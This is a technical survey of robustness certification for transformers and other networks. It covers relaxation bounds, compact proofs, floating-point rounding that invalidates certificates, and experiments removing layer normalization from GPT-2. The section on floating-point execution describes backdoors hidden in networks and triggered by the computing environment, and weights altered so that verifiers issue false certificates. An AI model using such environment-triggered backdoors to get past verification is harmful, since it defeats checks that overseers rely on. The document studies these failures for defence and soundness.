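Later researchers improved the relaxations. *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (2021) reports average certified radii 28 times as large as the previous state of the art. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives much tighter bounds for the softmax. Earlier verifiers replaced each step of the softmax with straight lines, and the errors accumulated. The 2023 paper instead derives a curved bound for the whole function and then takes a single tangent plane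 to it.

They tested this on image classifiers with attention layers. When each pixel could change by up to 5/256 of its range, the verifier certified 71.6% of test images for the medium-sized network, up from 30%. For the largest network and changes of up to 6/256, it certified only 11.6%, up from 1.6%. Each comparison used the same trained network, so the improvement came entirely from the proof.

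Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, improved the bounds on products. For two factors between 0 and 1, the bound st ≥ 0 is good when both are small, and the bound st ≥ s + t − 1 is better when both are large. At s = t = 0.9, for example, the true product is 0.81 and the second bound gives 0.8. Any weighted average of the two bounds is also valid. Liu and colleagues used an optimizer to choose the weights for every product in the network to raise the proven lead of the correct class. On six-layer networks, this certified radii up to 3.6 times those of Shi and colleagues' method. It was also far slower, averaging about 16 minutes per task on the six-layer SST network, compared with 11 seconds.

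Six years after the first verifier, Liu and colleagues still left the variance out of normalization in the transformers they trained for these tests. These transformers had up to six layers and a width of 512. The researchers also tested TinyBERT, a compact pretrained model with four layers. GPT-3, from 2020, is far larger than any of these networks. *STR-Cert* (2024), a verifier for systems that read text in images, also uses a normalization layer that only subtracts the mean.

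Some researchers change more of the network to avoid approximation. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers More Robust?*, compute the exact distance to the nearest input that changes a prediction. To do so, they drop the division from layer normalization and replace the softmax with sparsemax, which subtracts a threshold from each score and sets negative results to zero. For scores of 1 and 0, the softmax gives weights of about 0.73 and 0.27, while sparsemax gives 1 and 0.

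Their application is a system that warns drivers when a car is about to leave its lane. They found that the sparsemax transformers tended to be less robust than MLPs of similar size but were generally more accurate. They also showed that sparsemax and softmax transformers perform similarly, but similar performance on ordinary inputs does not imply similar distances to the nearest failure. They therefore answer the title's question exactly for sparsemax transformers but leave it open for standard ones.

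*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaces layer normalization with BandNorm, a piecewise linear function that a solver can treat exactly. The verifier may still return "unknown" when a set of inputs crosses from one piece to another, so the paper also considers removing the final normalization. Each output score is then a linear function of the final vector in the residual stream. If each entry of that vector can move by at most r, the top token y is certain to stay ahead of token t exactly when its lead is more than r‖u_y − u_t‖₁. Here u_y and u_t are the two tokens' unembedding vectors, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. For example, if the lead is 2 and ‖u_y − u_t‖₁ is 4, the certified radius is 0.5. This radius applies to changes in a vector inside the network, so a guarantee about changes to the prompt would also require a bound on how far those changes can move that vector.

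### Verifiers that keep standard layer normalization

Several papers from 2026 do analyze standard layer normalization. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) studies guarantees for edits that remove one skill from a network while preserving others. It applies bound propagation to a transformer with ordinary softmax and layer normalization. Because the bounds may be loose, it also searches for attacks. The true radius lies between the certified radius and the size of the smallest successful attack found, so the certified radius is too small by at most the difference between them. An attack search would also have helped with the standard networks in the comparison by Shi and colleagues.

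Depth remains a serious obstacle to certification. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports tests on a synthetic four-layer transformer. With a perturbation size of 0.005, passing enclosures from layer to layer certified 12.5% of queries at layer 2 and none at layer 3. With a size of 0.01, this method certified none at either layer.

The paper's alternative linearizes all the earlier layers once, around the original input, and adds an allowance for the linearization error. This gave certificates in every setting where the layer-by-layer method had failed. But the allowance is an estimate from 30 randomly perturbed inputs, and the true error could be larger for inputs that weren't sampled, so the result is good evidence for the claim but not a proof.

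*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) narrows the question to a single attention head in GPT-2's architecture. In one application, it bounds how much the head directly adds to the difference between two output tokens' logits, with the scale σ of the final layer normalization frozen. Freezing σ can change this amount, but not what the head adds to the residual stream before the normalization. If the real σ is half the frozen value, the head's real contribution to the logit difference is twice the one calculated. Freezing cannot change the contribution's sign, because σ is always positive, but a proof that one head favours the correct token does not prove that the whole model chooses it.

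### From word vectors to words

A certified radius around a word's vector also may not correspond to the changes people care about. A user can replace one word with another but can't type a vector between two words. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the region around a word's vector may contain few meaningful words. If it contains no other words, the certificate covers no sentence a person could write except the original. The proof is still correct, and the radius may even be large compared with those of other verifiers.

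The problem is smaller for images and sound, where small continuous changes occur. For text, researchers can choose a region that fits the threat better. Liu and colleagues mention boxes around groups of meaningful words, and *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* certifies long texts in which an attacker may replace every word with any of its synonyms. This guarantee is much closer to what a user of the classifier would want to know, although it depends on a good list of synonyms.

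Rounding is a further difference between what a verifier usually analyzes and what runs, since most verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact.

### Compact proofs about small transformers

The compact proofs of Gross and colleagues use no substitutions inside the network and cover all of its possible inputs. The team trained 151 one-layer transformers of width 32, each from a different random seed, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63.

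The researchers write a program that takes a model's weights and returns a number, and they prove once that, for any model with this architecture, the number never exceeds that model's accuracy. Running the program on a particular model completes the proof and gives that model's certificate. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

The shorter proofs rely on an account of how the models work. The QK circuit gives larger numbers more attention, almost regardless of which number comes last. Each step up in value raises the attention score by about 1.24 on average, which multiplies the attention weight by about 3.4. The OV circuit then copies the numbers that receive attention. For example, if the input contains one 50 and three 49s, the 50 gets a little over half of the attention, which is usually enough for the model to output 50.

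Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. These are some of them, with accuracy bounds averaged over the 151 models:

| Strategy | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick described below | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with a simple approximation of the QK circuit | 2²² | 67.5% |
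| Sub-cubic, with a simple approximation of the direct path | 2²¹ | 63.3% |
| The same, with a cruder bound on the leftover error | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

The brute-force proof has to cover all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million.

The cubic proof, named for how its computation grows with the number of possible values, checks only sequences with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. Gross and colleagues prove that if the model is right on all such simplified versions of a sequence, it is right on the original. This cuts the computation by a factor of about four million. The bound falls below the true accuracy because the proof counts a sequence as an error if the model fails on any simplified version, even if it gets the original right.

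The sub-cubic proofs save more computation by analyzing parts of the model separately. For instance, they assume the worst-case effect of the direct path, which carries the last number past the attention head to the output, whether or not it can occur together with the worst case in other parts of the model.

This loses information in the same way as interval arithmetic. Suppose one part contributes −y and another contributes y + z, where y is between 0 and 10 and z is between 0 and 1. Their sum is z, which is never negative, but adding their separate minimums gives a lower bound of −10. The averaging trick averages the second part over z, which gives y + 0.5, and moves that average into the first part. The first part becomes 0.5 and the second becomes z − 0.5, which is at least −0.5, so the lower bound rises to 0. Without this trick, the proved accuracy falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

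In the last row, the program can guarantee correct answers on only about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs, although the model answers nearly all 16.8 million correctly.

More accurate explanations of the models gave tighter bounds. Several proof strategies treat the QK circuit as if it depended only on the size of the number that receives attention. Among proofs of the same length, the bounds tended to be tighter for models in which this was closer to true.

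### Structureless errors

Gross and colleagues expect the problem behind the near-zero bounds to matter for larger models. The scores in the QK circuit come from a product of four matrices: the embedding, query and key matrices, and the embedding again. The full product is very close to a rank-one matrix. But multiplying the matrices out takes a lot of computation when the vocabulary is large, so a shorter proof would approximate each matrix separately and bound the errors.

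Each leftover is small and has no pattern that the researchers can describe, so they call the resulting errors structureless. In the real product, these errors largely cancel, but a proof has to allow for the worst way they could combine unless there is a proven reason that they cancel. This made the error bound orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy bound became trivial.

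Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 errors, each of size 0.01. If their signs are independent, the total is typically about 0.3. If all the signs agree, it is 10. If a second layer then adds up 1,000 such totals, the typical result is about 10 and the worst case is 10,000. The ratio of the worst case to the typical case rises from about 30 to 1,000 and keeps growing with every layer. BlockCert's bound grows with depth for a similar reason.

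Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short explanation of why such errors fail to accumulate. If so, even a perfect understanding of a network's main mechanism would not yield a short proof about the network. They suggest relaxing the worst-case standard and using heuristic estimates of typical behaviour. The Alignment Research Center, which funded their project, takes this approach in its estimators.

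The accuracy bounds hold for the models studied because the proofs include every error term. The simplification is in the choice of model and task. The inputs are uniformly random, and "the largest of four numbers" completely specifies correct behaviour, whereas hardly any use of a language model has a complete specification. Gross and colleagues leave models with MLPs or layer normalization to future work. Layer normalization is likely to be especially difficult for such proofs. A proof about all inputs needs a lower bound on σ that holds for every input, whereas Shi and colleagues needed one only for small changes to a single word, and even then dividing by σ made the certified radius tiny.

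## Certificates for exact arithmetic and networks run in floating point

Even a certificate for an unaltered network usually covers a version that computes with real numbers, while the deployed network rounds the result of nearly every operation. The real-number version is a substitute for the deployed network, and the transfer gap g is the largest change in output that rounding can cause.

### Rounding and the order of operations

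The standard 32-bit floating-point format keeps about seven significant digits. Near 100 million, the numbers it can represent are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000 again. As a result, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1.

A neural network layer adds hundreds or thousands of products, and hardware and software determine the order. *TAO* (2025) attributes differences between runs of the same network to reordered sums, software that fuses several operations into one, and variation in scheduling. Many accelerators also use 16-bit or 8-bit formats, which round much more coarsely.

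Rounding can break a property that holds for real numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, the activation function x/(1 + |x|), which never decreases as x grows in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but an input of about 15.000003 gives about 0.93749994. The denominator for the larger input rounds up enough to make the fraction smaller.

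### False claims from a complete verifier

A floating-point error in the seventh digit can invalidate a proof only if the proof's margin is smaller than the error. Complete verifiers, which either prove a property or find a counterexample, can produce proofs with almost no margin, because they compute the exact minimum of the correct class's lead in score over the other classes rather than a loose lower bound.

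Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested the complete verifier MIPVerify on small image classifiers. They took 32 test images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and 32 colour photographs (CIFAR-10), all of which MIPVerify had certified. They darkened each image until MIPVerify only just certified it, then searched the certified region for an image that the network, as actually run, classified differently. They repeated the search for five standard implementations of the network's convolution layers. The table shows how many of the 32 images in each set led to a false claim:

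| Implementation | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics card, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics card, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics card, Winograd method | 7 | 25 |

In total, the claim was false in 82 of 320 cases, most often with the Winograd method, which is faster but rounds less accurately. The weights were the same throughout, so a certificate that holds for one implementation may fail for another.

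Jia and Rinard moved every image to the edge of what MIPVerify could certify, so these counts don't estimate how often certificates fail in normal use. If the smallest leads of ordinary certified images were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and rounding could change a lead by at most 0.0001, only about one image in 10,000 would be at risk.

Loose bounds give a verifier some accidental protection against false certificates. CROWN, which uses bound propagation, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones, because its bounds were too loose to certify images so close to the robustness boundary. However, when Jia and Rinard could choose the network's weights and architecture, they found false certificates from CROWN too, under all five implementations.

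### Theoretical and practical soundness

The verifier also rounds its calculations. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports adversarial examples inside certified radii even for linear models, whose radii have an exact formula. Its remedy is rounded interval arithmetic, in which the verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the interval always contains the real-number answer.

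An interval that is correct for real numbers may still not contain the deployed network's output. Szász and colleagues (2025) therefore distinguish theoretical soundness, bounding the output at full precision, from practical soundness, bounding the output as computed. In the sum above, a verifier that calculates (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 with careful rounding gets an interval containing only 1, which is correct for real numbers. If the deployed program adds the 1 before subtracting, its output is 0, which is outside the interval.

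An attacker can exploit this difference. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, describes how Szász and colleagues planted hidden behaviour in networks that is triggered by the computing environment, such as the order of summation or the precision, instead of by a special input. A verifier that assumes a different environment from the one the network runs in has no basis for ruling out such behaviour. In Murray's view, this mismatch undermines any verifier.

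The organizers of the annual verification competition have had to decide what counts as a correct answer when rounding matters. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that earlier editions accepted counterexamples that violated the stated constraints by a small tolerance. As a result, one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both answers could count as correct.

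Since 2026, a counterexample's input has to satisfy the constraints exactly, and the organizers run the network on it with one fixed version of the software. If the output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the team still gets full points, but the organizers don't use the result to penalize tools that proved the property. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that in the most extreme borderline cases, the answer depends on the implementation.

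### Wrong verdicts and slow repairs

Tsao and Talbot (2026) ran several leading verifiers on nine small problems from a benchmark for testing whether verifiers are correct, in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*. They turned off the attacks that many verifiers first use to look for counterexamples. On two problems that had counterexamples, the CPU version of α,β-CROWN and the GPU version of another verifier, PyRAT, declared the network safe. Tsao and Talbot attribute such errors to floating-point arithmetic. α,β-CROWN had solved the whole benchmark without error when using its competition settings, which include attacks.

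PyRAT's CPU version can use rounded interval arithmetic. It made no mistakes in this test, but it solved only one of the nine problems within five minutes, partly because switching the CPU's rounding mode is slow. Tsao and Talbot's own verifier, JET, also made no mistakes and solved two. Nine problems are too few to estimate error rates, but they show how much careful rounding can slow a verifier down.

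Another approach is to verify the program that runs, including every rounding step. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11%, a wrong one on 3%, and none on the rest. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

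Developers can also change the network so that floating-point error no longer matters. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and activations to multiples of fixed steps. If every exact result is a multiple of 0.01 and the computed result is off by less than 0.005, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact result. The network then computes the same function on every machine, and the transfer gap from floating-point error is zero. As with the altered transformers in the previous section, the certificate is useful only if the developer deploys the restricted network.

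Fixing the order of operations would remove the variation between machines but not the rounding. According to *TAO*, doing this makes systems substantially slower and takes substantial engineering effort.

### A certificate with a rounding margin

Murray's approach leaves the network unchanged and bounds the effect of rounding. It starts from the Lipschitz check described earlier, m(x) > Lε, where m(x) is the top class's lead over a rival at input x, L is the most this lead can change per unit of distance, and ε is the certified distance.

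This check does not carry over directly to floating point, because a rounded network has no Lipschitz constant. Two inputs can be extremely close and still fall on different sides of a rounding step, which changes the output by a fixed amount. Murray therefore keeps the constant L of the real-number network and adds two error terms:

m(x) − Lε − E₁ − E₂ > 0

Here m(x) is the lead that the deployed network computes. Subtracting E₁, the largest possible rounding error in the lead at x, gives a lower bound on the real-number lead at x. Subtracting Lε extends that bound to any input x′ within distance ε. Subtracting E₂, the largest possible rounding error in the lead anywhere in that region, gives a lower bound on the lead the deployed network computes at x′. This applies the transfer inequality twice, first from the deployed network to the real-number network and then back.

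Murray bounds the errors layer by layer. A layer can amplify incoming error by roughly as much as its weight matrix can lengthen a vector. It also adds new error, which grows with the magnitude of its inputs and with n·u, where n is the number of inputs and u is the format's relative rounding error. For 784 inputs in 32-bit arithmetic, u is 2⁻²⁴ and n·u is about 0.00005.

The bound on each sum holds for any order of addition, so it is sound in practice but loose. For the three-number sum above, the same kind of analysis gives an error bound of 2 × 2⁻²⁴ × 200,000,001, or about 24. Both possible outputs, 0 and 1, are well within 24 of the true answer.

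Before deployment, developers can tighten the bound by running the network in 64-bit arithmetic and measuring how far the 32-bit version deviates. Murray adds a proven bound on the 64-bit run's error and, because the measurement covers only x, still uses a worst-case bound for the rest of the region. Suppose the lead is 0.5, Lε is 0.45, and E₁ and E₂ are both 0.03. The real-number check passes by 0.05, but the new check fails by 0.01. If the measurement reduces E₁ to 0.005, the new check passes by 0.015.

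Murray tested this method on six classifiers. The table shows the share of test inputs it certified in 32-bit arithmetic:

| Task | Real-number check | With worst-case rounding margin | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Fashion MNIST clothing | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |
| HIGGS particle physics | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
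| EMNIST characters, 62 classes | 86.2% | 85.0% | 85.7% |
| EMNIST characters, 47 classes | 77.8% | 74.1% | 76.2% |

The loss is small except on CIFAR-10, where the inputs are about 207 times as long as the certified distance, compared with 35 times for the 62-class EMNIST model. This ratio matters because rounding error grows with the size of the input, while Lε grows with the certified distance. The network's size doesn't explain the difference, because the EMNIST model has the same hidden layers as the CIFAR-10 model and lost only about one percentage point.

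Accounting for rounding inside bound propagation can reduce the number of certified inputs much more, because every product in the analysis adds an error term and these errors compound. Murray compared the method with a version of GPUPoly, a verifier of this type, that counted only part of the 32-bit rounding error. On the 47-class EMNIST task, the share of inputs that GPUPoly proved robust and the network classified correctly fell from 54.5% to 0.7%. With Murray's method and measurements, it fell from 71.3% to 70.1%.

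The proof assistant Rocq has checked Murray's theorems but not the program that issues the certificates. The program handles only fully connected ReLU networks, and the theory assumes standard rounding rules, with fused operations and hardware-specific methods left to future work. The work therefore does not yet cover transformers as companies run them.

### Networks that nobody designed to exploit rounding

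Murray also tested whether rounding matters for ordinary networks, using a certifier by Tobler and colleagues that computes in exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of correctness. Any false certificate therefore had to come from rounding in the network. The first search, which allowed any input and any distance, found false certificates for all three image classifiers, but only at distances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. People normally certify these models at distances of 0.141 to 0.3.

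Murray then searched at those normal distances, starting from every certified test image and allowing only images with ordinary pixel values, and found no false certificate for any of the three models. The rounding error was far smaller than the combined slack from the loose Lipschitz bound and the spare lead of most images.

The result changed when Murray altered the weights to amplify rounding errors. The altered MNIST model was still 98.33% accurate, compared with 98.40% before, and the exact certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, the search found a nearby image that the model classified differently. The search also refuted 204 certificates (2.5%) for the altered Fashion MNIST model and 370 (7.9%) for the altered CIFAR-10 model. The certifier could not distinguish the altered models from the originals because it does not account for rounding. Murray's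 floating-point check certified no images for the altered models at these distances.

How much rounding matters therefore depends partly on who supplies the network. A developer who certifies their own small 32-bit classifier has little reason to expect a false certificate from a verifier with some slack. An auditor who receives someone else's weights can't assume that the rounding errors are small, and high test accuracy is no evidence that they are.

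The evidence about ordinary networks is also limited. Murray's search covered only three small models and can miss counterexamples, so finding none does not prove that none exist. None of these studies measured how often rounding invalidates certificates for large networks.

Lower precision could make the problem more common. When Murray ran the same image classifiers in 16-bit arithmetic, false certificates appeared at distances of up to 0.009, thousands of times larger than in 32-bit arithmetic and much closer to the distances people certify. Neither Murray's method nor GPUPoly certified anything at this precision. With 3,072 inputs, as in the CIFAR-10 model, n·u is 1.5, so the bound on a sum's error can exceed the sum itself. Some accelerators multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products in 32-bit arithmetic, and Murray expects that modelling this would make useful certificates possible.

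## Experiments that fix or remove layer normalization in trained models

Researchers have mostly obtained certificates for small or altered networks. But they can measure a simplification's effect on a trained language model by running the model intact and then with a component fixed or removed. Layer normalization suits this test because interpretability researchers routinely treat its scale as a constant.

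### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution uses the additive structure of the residual stream to estimate how much each component, such as an attention head or a single MLP neuron, adds to the logit of a possible next token. If c is one component's output, r the final residual stream, W the unembedding matrix and σ the standard deviation of r on the current input, the method assigns that component the logits

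DLA(c) = W (c − mean(c)) / σ

Here W includes the learned scaling γ. The formula omits the shift β because β adds the same constants to the logits on every input. Since every component shares one σ, the contributions from a single run add up exactly to the model's logits, apart from those constants.

But σ depends on all the components together. If c were missing, σ would be different, so the component's real direct effect is the difference between two full calculations:

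DE(c) = W·LN(r) − W·LN(r − c)

Direct logit attribution replaces this with a calculation in which σ stays frozen, which makes it a substitution.

Suppose three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0, so the top token has a probability of 0.87. Now suppose the stream gains a component that is orthogonal to the rest of it, √3 times as long, and mapped to zero by the unembedding matrix. This doubles the stream's length and therefore σ, which halves the logits to 2, 1 and 0 and lowers the top token's probability to 0.67. Attribution gives this component a score of zero for every token. That score is adequate for finding which token ranks first, but it misses the component's entire effect on the model's confidence.

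### Confidence neurons

Trained models contain components much like this one. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied neurons in the last MLP layer that have unusually large output weights but almost no direct influence on the logits. Training usually penalizes large weights, so a model is unlikely to keep them unless they are useful. Researchers call these neurons confidence neurons or entropy neurons, after the entropy of the model's prediction, which is higher when the probability is spread over more tokens.

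The unembedding matrix of GPT-2 Small turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits. A singular value decomposition splits the 768-dimensional space into directions and gives the factor by which the matrix stretches each one. For about a dozen directions, this factor is close to zero. Confidence neurons write almost exclusively into these directions. They lengthen the residual stream vector without favouring any token, which causes the final layer normalization to shrink all the other contributions.

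To test this, Stolfo and colleagues set a neuron's activation to its average value and measured how much the loss changed, once with σ free to change and once with σ held at its original value. The two measurements did not differ significantly for 100 randomly selected neurons, but they differed a lot for confidence neurons. Changes in σ accounted for about 80% of these neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in the Pythia and Gemma models. The researchers don't know why the models differ. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, may be a factor, because a Pythia model trained with it had a more pronounced near-zero subspace than a matching model trained without it.

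One of these neurons in GPT-2 Small seems to act as a hedge. It slightly increases the loss when the model is right, but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. Its effect is strongest on repeated text, where language models become very sure of the next token. When researchers repeated a 100-token passage and kept the neuron from rising above its usual level during the repeat, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%. In ordinary text with short repeated phrases, it fell by up to 20%. An analysis with a frozen scale would give this neuron little weight, even though it protects the model from overconfidence.

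*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) later found similar neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and reported that they were largely the same neurons before and after the training that turns a base model into an assistant. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes learned features in Gemma 2 2B that lie in the same kind of near-zero subspace. Some correlate strongly with output entropy, but removing others barely changes it. Lying in this subspace is therefore not enough to establish that a component regulates confidence.

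### Rescaling after the loss of an attention head

A frozen scale also distorts the measured importance of ordinary components. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derived an exact formula for what happens to the correct token's logit when someone replaces a head's output and nothing else responds except the final normalization:

change in logit = (σ/σ′ − 1) · logit + (σ/σ′) · ΔDLA

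Here σ and σ′ are the scales before and after the replacement, and ΔDLA is the change that attribution predicts. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15 and the head contributes 0.5 to it. Removing the head lowers σ by about 2%, so σ/σ′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, less than half the −0.5 that attribution predicts. The change in scale is small, but it multiplies the whole logit, which is much larger than one head's contribution.

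In self-repair, the rest of a model compensates for a missing component. Researchers had mostly looked for the cause in later attention heads and MLPs, but Rushing and Nanda estimate that the normalization scale alone may account for 30% of self-repair.

The size of the effect depends on what replaces the head's output. One test used the 2% of tokens where a particular head in Pythia-160M had its greatest direct effect. Replacing the head's output with its output on unrelated text lowered σ on 91% of these tokens, and replacing it with zero lowered σ on all of them. Setting a head's output to zero can raise the correct token's logit even when the head was supporting that token.

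Freezing the normalization scale σ can also be the right choice. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a method for finding backup heads, which become more active when the heads that normally do a job are disabled. With σ frozen, the known backup heads kept 81% of their increase in effect, so rescaling does not explain most of the increase. Freezing σ also made these heads easier to tell apart from the others because it suppressed background changes elsewhere in the model.

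### Removing normalization by fine-tuning

Freezing σ during an analysis leaves the model unchanged. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni and colleagues changed the model itself, producing versions of GPT-2 that run without any layer normalization. They replaced σ with a constant, its average over many tokens, which lets the whole normalization step merge into the neighbouring weights.

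Making this change everywhere at once ruins the model. The researchers therefore removed one normalization step at a time and trained the model for a few steps between removals. They started with the inputs to the MLPs, then moved to the inputs to the queries and keys, then to the values, and removed the final normalization last. They also added a penalty for differences in σ between positions in the text. Fine-tuning ranged from 300 steps for GPT-2 Small to 800 for GPT-2 XL, the largest version, with about half a million tokens per step.

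Fine-tuning changes a model by itself, so as a control, the researchers fine-tuned a second copy of each model for the same number of steps with layer normalization intact and without the penalty. They then compared the cross-entropy loss of all three versions on OpenWebText, the source of the fine-tuning data, and on The Pile, which is broader and includes a lot of computer code.

| Model | OpenWebText: original | Control | Without normalization | The Pile: original | Control | Without normalization |
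|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.10 | 3.01 | 3.08 | 2.85 | 2.85 | 2.89 |
| Medium | 2.81 | 2.74 | 2.76 | 2.52 | 2.58 | 2.66 |
| Large | 2.66 | 2.62 | 2.64 | 2.53 | 2.62 | 2.75 |
| XL | 2.56 | 2.48 | 2.51 | 2.44 | 2.47 | 130.22 |

On OpenWebText, removing normalization raises cross-entropy loss by 0.01 to 0.07 compared with the control. For GPT-2 XL the increase is 0.025, so the probability of the correct token is typically about 2.5% lower in relative terms. Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap, so normalization seems to provide a small but lasting benefit.

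### Attribution and confidence without normalization

Baroni and colleagues then checked how well direct logit attribution matches the real direct effect. For every attention head in GPT-2 Small, they compared the two on 1,000 passages and divided the average difference by the average size of the real effect. The error was 49% in the original model (confidence interval 30% to 66%), 58% in the control, and exactly zero in the model without normalization.

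The zero error follows from the algebra, since the two formulas are identical when σ is constant. The 49% error is more informative because it measures the transfer gap in a real model, at least on average. It applies to removing a head's output completely. A gentler replacement might give a smaller error, since complete removal was the replacement that disturbed σ most often in Rushing and Nanda's experiment. Attribution patching, a gradient-based shortcut discussed in the next section, did not become more accurate.

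The confidence neurons stopped working once normalization was removed. In the original GPT-2 Medium, fixing the three strongest ones at their average values lowered the entropy of the output by more than 3% and changed the loss by only about 0.1%. Fixing them had a weaker effect in the control and no measurable effect in the model without normalization. This is good evidence that the neurons act through σ, because removing the proposed mechanism also removed the effect.

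The altered model was also overconfident. The average entropy of GPT-2 Medium's predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53. Its calibration error, the average gap between the model's confidence and how often it is right, rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints the first figure as 0.0019, but the confidence interval beside it runs from 0.018 to 0.020, so this is almost certainly a misprint.)

The loss of the confidence neurons is only part of the explanation. When the researchers disabled the three strongest ones in the GPT-2 Small control, its entropy matched that of the model without normalization, but the losses still differed by about 0.06. Fine-tuning may also account for some of the overconfidence, because the GPT-2 Medium figures compare the altered model with the original, not the control. In GPT-2 XL, ordinary fine-tuning lowered entropy from 2.396 to 2.358. The version without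 normalization had an entropy of 2.381, but its calibration error was slightly worse than the control's, at 0.025 compared with 0.022.

### Three texts that raised the average loss to 130

On most text from The Pile, the altered GPT-2 XL does about as well as the original, despite its overall loss of 130. Its median loss is 1.09, compared with 1.01 for the original. The range that contains 99.9% of the losses is also similar, ending at 48.6 for the altered model and 43.0 for the original.

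Three of the 10,000 test texts cause the high average. They make up about 0.03% of the tokens, so the average loss on those tokens must be above 400,000. The loss on single tokens reached 5 million. Guessing at random among all 50,257 tokens would give a loss of 10.8 per token.

The three texts contain a court opinion, code in the programming language Go and a C++ header file, and none is an attack on the model. In each text, the problem began just after a line break, at a form feed, a tab or a second line break. Baroni and colleagues report that these combinations did not occur in the fine-tuning data. When they filtered out all texts containing tokens that never appear in OpenWebText, the altered model's average loss was 2.40, compared with 2.37 for the original.

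Layer normalization makes losses of this size impossible. As Kan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization*, state, its output always lies on a fixed ellipsoid, however large the input is. Before the learned scaling and shift, the normalized vector has length √d, which is 40 for GPT-2 XL with its 1,600 dimensions. (The small constant ε can only make it shorter.) This caps the logits and therefore the loss. If z_t is the logit of token t, u_t its unembedding vector with γ merged in, and y the correct token, then:

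loss ≤ log(50,257) + max over t of (z_t − z_y)

z_t − z_y ≤ 40 ‖u_t − u_y‖ + b_t − b_y

The constants b_t and b_y come from the shift β. The right-hand side of the second line depends only on the weights, so the cap holds for every possible text. The original model has this guarantee by design, though the cap may be loose. With a constant in place of σ, the logits grow in proportion to the residual stream, so an input that makes the stream 10,000 times longer also makes the logits 10,000 times larger. The internal normalization steps are also gone, so a huge vector can pass through one layer after another at full size.

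### A later method without the extreme losses

A newer method, from *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall, 2026), avoids the failure on The Pile. It fades out the selected normalization steps together instead of removing them one by one. The paper also explains why the final normalization step is the hardest to remove.

Doubling the logits 2, 1 and 0 from the earlier example reduces the loss from 0.41 to 0.14 if the top token is correct, but raises it from 1.41 to 2.14 if the second token is correct. With a final normalization step, the model can't double its logits by making the residual stream longer, because the step cancels the change. Kanavalau and colleagues prove that without this step, every example on which the correct token has the highest logit pushes the stream to grow. They counteract this with a penalty that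 keeps σ near a fixed target. Baroni and colleagues' penalty only kept σ consistent within each batch, so the overall level of σ could drift.

With the new method, GPT-2 XL has an average loss of 2.53 on The Pile if the final normalization stays and 2.65 if all normalization is removed, compared with 2.47 for the fine-tuned control. Removing normalization therefore doesn't inevitably produce the loss of 130. But these figures are also averages, and a failure on one text in 100,000 would usually not show up in a test on 10,000 texts. Kanavalau and colleagues leave robustness to extreme activations and unfamiliar inputs as an open question.

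### Two readings of the results

Baroni and colleagues conclude that layer normalization "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". The evidence for this claim is strong if it refers to average prediction on familiar text. The result holds for four model sizes with a proper control, and a second team reproduced it with a different method.

The same experiments support another reading equally well, in which normalization has important effects that barely change the average loss. In this reading, it lets the model lower its confidence without changing how it ranks the tokens, and it prevents extreme outputs on rare inputs. Someone who wants to compress a model or speed it up may care mainly about the average. The second reading matters more for a safety guarantee, which also has to cover inputs like the court opinion and the source code.

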